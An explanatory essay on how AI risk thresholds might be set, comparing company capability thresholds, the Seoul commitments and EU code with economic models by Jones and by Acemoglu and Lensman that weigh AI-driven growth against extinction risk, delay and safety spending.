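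AI companies have mostly defined their limits by what their models can do. A capability threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and a company whose model reaches it has to add safeguards before going further. Regulators also use the computing power used to train a model, because they can measure it early. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies stricter rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Computing power, capability and risk form a chain much like emissions, temperature and damage. Each link is harder to measure than the one before but closer to what people care about.

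A capability is an imperfect guide to risk. Suppose a model doubles the chance that an attempt to make a biological weapon succeeds, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. With ten attempts a year, it adds about 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of at least one success. With a hundred attempts, the same model adds almost 9 points. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was.

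"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds when making decisions. The German council similarly used temperature as a proxy for damage to ecosystems. But the council could compare temperatures with those of past climates, whereas AI companies have no historical record of what happens when a machine acquires a dangerous capability.

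### Promises, codes and red lines

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. According to the UK government, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that twenty-seven countries agreed to develop shared thresholds.

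The companies' promise resembles a guardrail because it contains no exception for cost. But each company sets its own limit, which it may define by capabilities, estimated risk or the strength of its safeguards. By March 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In a discussion described in OECD.AI's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, participants noted that developers often set capability thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action, and several found it hard to translate between a capability and a level of risk.

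The European Union went further with the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The experts who led the drafting describe the code on artificialintelligenceact.eu as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a company must set its criteria for acceptable risk in advance and may release a model only if every systemic risk meets them. The criteria must be measurable and based on capabilities, but the company decides how much risk is acceptable.

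This stops a company from moving the line just before a profitable release, but the company can still draw a lax line from the start. In a template that METR wrote for companies following the code, the example of an unacceptable risk from cyberattacks describes what a model can do on its own and gives no probability of harm.

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. A red line forbids something outright, such as releasing a system that can copy itself without permission. The ban itself doesn't specify acceptable odds, but someone still has to decide how sure a company must be that its system cannot do the forbidden thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued for a numerical ceiling on the risk of extinction, by analogy with nuclear power. A ceiling of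 one in 100 million a year, for instance, would be a hundred times stricter than the risk to a single person that British nuclear regulators consider broadly acceptable.

### Where a number could come from

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators choose an acceptable risk by looking at the risks people already take, such as driving, by copying another industry, or by weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied another industry, but the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people still ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

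Shipping regulators are among the few who have tried to weigh deaths against benefits. They took aviation as a model of good safety, worked out how much benefit it delivers for each death, and applied that ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the world than to the company that made it.

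A risk limit must also specify which risks count toward it. American regulators once allowed rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers, such as falling debris and toxic gas, but later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. AI risk would have to be added up across companies as well. If ten companies are each allowed an independent risk of 0.1 percent a year, the world faces a risk of about 1 percent a year, or about a third over 40 years. A global ceiling would therefore have to be divided among companies, much as a carbon budget is divided among countries.

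Regulators may want to count only the risk a new model adds to what is already possible. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also include their rivals' expected models in that baseline, each can argue that its own model adds little risk, and all of them can behave recklessly. A strict threshold also tempts companies to produce low estimates. Regulators could require outside assessors or make their own estimates, but Koessler and colleagues consider all such estimates too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision.

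### Jones's calculation

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, started from the benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, using AI for T years has two effects:

consumption per person = today's consumption × e^(g × T)

chance that humanity survives = e^(−r × T)

Here g is the growth rate with AI, which Jones sets at 10 percent a year, and r is the yearly risk of extinction, which he sets at 1 percent. To keep the model simple, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors' income then stays constant forever.

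One more year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent in every later year. It also carries a 1 percent chance of losing all those years. The size of the population and the discount rate affect the gain and the loss equally, so they cancel out. The planner should therefore stop when

value of a year of life = g / r

with the value measured in years of consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Consumption is about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth roughly 6 years of consumption. With Jones's numbers g / r is 10, so the planner keeps using AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10.

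How long this takes depends on the elasticity η, which also appears in the Ramsey rule. When η is 1, which economists call log utility, the value of a year of life rises by 1 each time consumption grows about 2.7-fold. Raising it from 6 to 10 therefore requires people to become 55 times as rich. With consumption growing at 10 percent a year, this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 33 percent.

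The table gives the best number of years and the total risk. Jones reports results for yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent with an η of 1, 2 or 3, and the other results follow from his formulas. Nordhaus used an η of 1.45 in DICE-2016.

| Yearly risk | η = 1 | η = 1.45 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 22 years, 10% | 11 years, 5% | 5.7 years, 3% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 8.8 years, 8% | 4.5 years, 4% | 2.4 years, 2% |
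| 1.5% | 6.7 years, 10% | 1.7 years, 3% | 0.9 years, 1% | 0.5 years, 1% |
| 2% | never use AI | never use AI | never use AI | never use AI |

The acceptable total risk falls sharply as η rises, because extra money then adds less to people's well-being as they get richer. Someone with an η of 2 gains little from becoming 55 times as rich and could lose everything. The value of life rises faster with income, so the planner stops after only 4.5 years.

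In climate economics, lowering η from 1.45 to the experts' median of 1 lowers the optimal level of warming. In the AI case, the same change raises the acceptable risk of extinction from 8 to 33 percent, because it gives more weight to the wealth AI might bring. Whether a given value of η is cautious therefore depends on the danger being considered.

The model produces a ceiling on yearly risk. If AI gives 10 percent growth and a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, any risk above 1.67 percent a year is too high, whatever the value of η. But when η is 1, the model doesn't produce a sensible ceiling on total risk. As AI gets safer, the planner uses it for so much longer that the total chance of extinction rises, approaching 63 percent as the yearly risk approaches zero.

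Jones calls his values for the yearly risk "completely made up" and says the paper is not meant to give an exact answer. One finding is that the best choice is sensitive to these values. If η is 1, a planner who raises the yearly risk estimate from 1 to 2 percent goes from using AI for 40 years to never using it.

### The effect of longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts AI. He calculates the highest chance of extinction at which adopting AI is still better than continuing without it. The LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* points out that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this cutoff the "Faust parameter".

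Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so people live to 100 on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite, which economists call a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
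|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With an η of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly raises the cutoff, because well-being then has an upper bound, and people in rich countries are already near it. Infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction if η were 1 or less, a result Jones finds unappealing.

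Longer lives change the answer much more than money does. Jones says mortality and extinction are "in the same units", since both take away years of life. He discounts future years at 2 percent a year, a rate that includes both time preference and the chance of dying. An endless stream of years is then worth 50 years today. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5 percent and makes the stream worth 67 years. Someone who values only years of life should therefore accept up to a 25 percent chance of extinction, which is close to the cutoffs in the table.

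Caring more about the future doesn't reliably make the planner more careful either. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the cutoff for an η of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality also makes the population grow faster forever, and a planner who barely discounts the future gives that growth enormous weight. In a simpler case without this growth, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

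### What a delay would cost

These cutoffs compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that safety research might lower the risk and that waiting for it could be the best choice. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post that builds on his paper, adds the option of pausing. Its results, corrected in August 2025 for a coding error, show that some pause is best under certain assumptions.

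We can calculate from Jones's formulas how much a delay must lower the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose η is 2, AI brings 10 percent growth without longer lives, and the one-time risk of extinction is 4 percent. Adoption passes the test because the risk is below the cutoff of 4.9 percent, but waiting a year is better if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.12 percentage points. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff is 29 percent. At a risk of 20 percent, waiting a year is then better if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.26 points. These thresholds are low because a delay only postpones the faster growth by a year, and everyone gets one more year of life before facing the risk. Being below the 29 percent cutoff is therefore a poor reason to take a 20 percent risk while safety is still improving.

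Society may also learn how dangerous AI is while it waits. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that grows faster but may turn out to be harmful. If disaster strikes, some industries that have switched cannot go back. The more capable the technology has become by then, the more damage it does.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. The estimated chance falls with each year that passes without a disaster, to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40. They assume that the harm would be one to five times the output of each industry using the technology, and that half of those industries would be unable to stop using it.

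The best policy is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because it also makes a disaster worse, while a short delay sacrifices little of a very valuable future. But in industries where the harm would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

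The long wait also depends on how people learn about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that they learn at the same pace however many industries use the technology. Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* shows that if people discover harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption is generally better because they find the harms sooner. This argument is stronger when people can reverse the adoption, so it applies much better to biased hiring software or faulty medical advice, which a government can withdraw, than to a disaster that nobody survives.

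### How much to spend on safety

If people are going to develop AI anyway, they can pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses Covid-19 as a benchmark. The United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person (around $85,000).

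In Jones's baseline case, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction that materializes after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending is 15.8 percent of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. None of these results counts the welfare of future generations.

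The baseline recommendation is hard to reconcile with the value of life used to derive it. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000. The model appears to mix its units, because it treats ten years of spending as a single period but values life in single years of consumption.

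Jones's simpler calculation is sounder. Spending 1 percent of output a year for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. Under the baseline assumption about effectiveness, it would lower the risk by only about 0.03 percentage points. Spending that much is therefore justified only if the starting risk is larger, safety research is more effective, or we give some weight to future generations. Jones assumes the effectiveness figure, so his evidence doesn't settle how effective the spending would be.

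### Thermometers and guesses

Thermometers show that the planet has warmed by about 1.4°C, so anyone can check how close it is to 2°C, but no instrument measures the probability of an AI catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues explain that estimates rely mostly on models and expert judgement, because there have been few incidents to learn from and researchers understand poorly how AI systems fail. The relevant information is also divided between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might misuse them. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

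Waiting for evidence helps little. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is either 1 or 2 percent, with equal probability. The chance of surviving ten years is 90 percent in the first case and 82 percent in the second, so ten safe years should raise the probability of the lower risk only from 50 to 53 percent. Yet in Jones's model, the best choice is to use AI for decades if the risk is 1 percent and not to use it at all if the risk is 2 percent. The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model learns faster because the danger there either exists or doesn't, and if it exists, it usually becomes apparent within a few decades.

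Warming also builds up slowly, so unless a tipping point is crossed, a government that has allowed too much can still limit the overshoot by cutting emissions faster. Cost-risk analysis treats a smaller overshoot as better than a larger one. Extinction can't be partial, so the nearest equivalent for AI is to act on less severe events. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which could improve risk estimates, but only if small accidents have the same causes as large ones.

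Economists who study AI also have no counterpart to the climate damage function, which researchers can at least compare with past harvests, deaths and economic growth. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed damages of one to five times output. They set the chance of disaster at 20 percent by doubling the median answer in a survey of experts, to allow for dangers short of extinction. Jones needs no damage function because he assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone. This makes his calculation clearer, but it leaves out catastrophes that kill many people without causing extinction.

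A ceiling on AI risk could be easier to enforce than a limit on warming. Emissions come from billions of people, so no regulator can prevent 2°C of warming with a single decision. Koessler and colleagues think much of the danger from AI could stem from a few decisions by a few companies, such as whether to train or release a model. A regulator with the right to inspect those companies could block a release.

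### The price of refusing and the people at risk

A decreed ceiling on AI risk has a shadow price, just as a limit on emissions does. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a one in a million risk of death is worth $10. A government that permanently bans an AI because its risk is slightly above one in a million therefore acts as if all the benefits of that AI were worth no more than $10 per person. With a ceiling of 0.01 percent the figure is $1,000, and with 1 percent it is $100,000. If AI could double life expectancy, people would probably value it at far more than $10.

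The translation assumes that the government will never get the benefits another way. If the ceiling only delays AI until it is safer, the price is just the cost of the delay, which is much smaller. The government may also reject the translation, as small island states might reject a price for 1.5°C. It could hold that nobody has the right to expose everyone else to a risk of death, however large the reward.

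An optimized ceiling raises that objection directly. With an η of 1, Jones's planner accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, which is an expected loss of about 2.7 billion people at today's population. Most of them would have had no say. A worker can refuse a dangerous job or demand higher pay, but nobody can opt out of human extinction or be compensated afterward. Koessler and colleagues mention the consent of those affected as another possible test of acceptable risk. Unanimous consent to a global danger is impossible, so governments would have to consent on people's behalf.

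People would also disagree about the gamble. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from growth and so should be more willing to risk their lives for it. With an η of 2, his formula implies that someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent in return for 10 percent growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 0.8 percent. These figures assume that poor people would share in the growth, which the model doesn't guarantee. Jones's planner also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equal to a 10 percent chance of extinction, and he acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse.

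Refusing AI also affects people who never agreed to the refusal. If AI could halve mortality, then on Jones's assumptions each year without it would mean about 40 million more deaths. Preventing those deaths is the strongest reason not to set the ceiling at zero, but it is a weaker reason to hurry, because even a small reduction in the risk of extinction can justify a year's delay.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments guided by the interests of all future people would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe even if this required extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They think democratic governments cannot act on such an argument, but that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The same appeal to the future can also favour recklessness, as in Jones's case where a planner accepts a 90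 percent risk for the sake of longer lives.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set a risk ceiling, but under the Seoul commitments and the European code companies set their own. Acemoglu and Lensman show why this is a problem even when everyone agrees about the danger. A company collects the profits from a new technology but bears only part of the damage if it goes wrong, so it adopts the technology too early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use by the harm that companies ignore, or banning it from the most dangerous industries until a disaster looks unlikely enough. The ban is a guardrail derived from an optimization, and to set it the regulator must estimate the harm in each industry and how likely it is.
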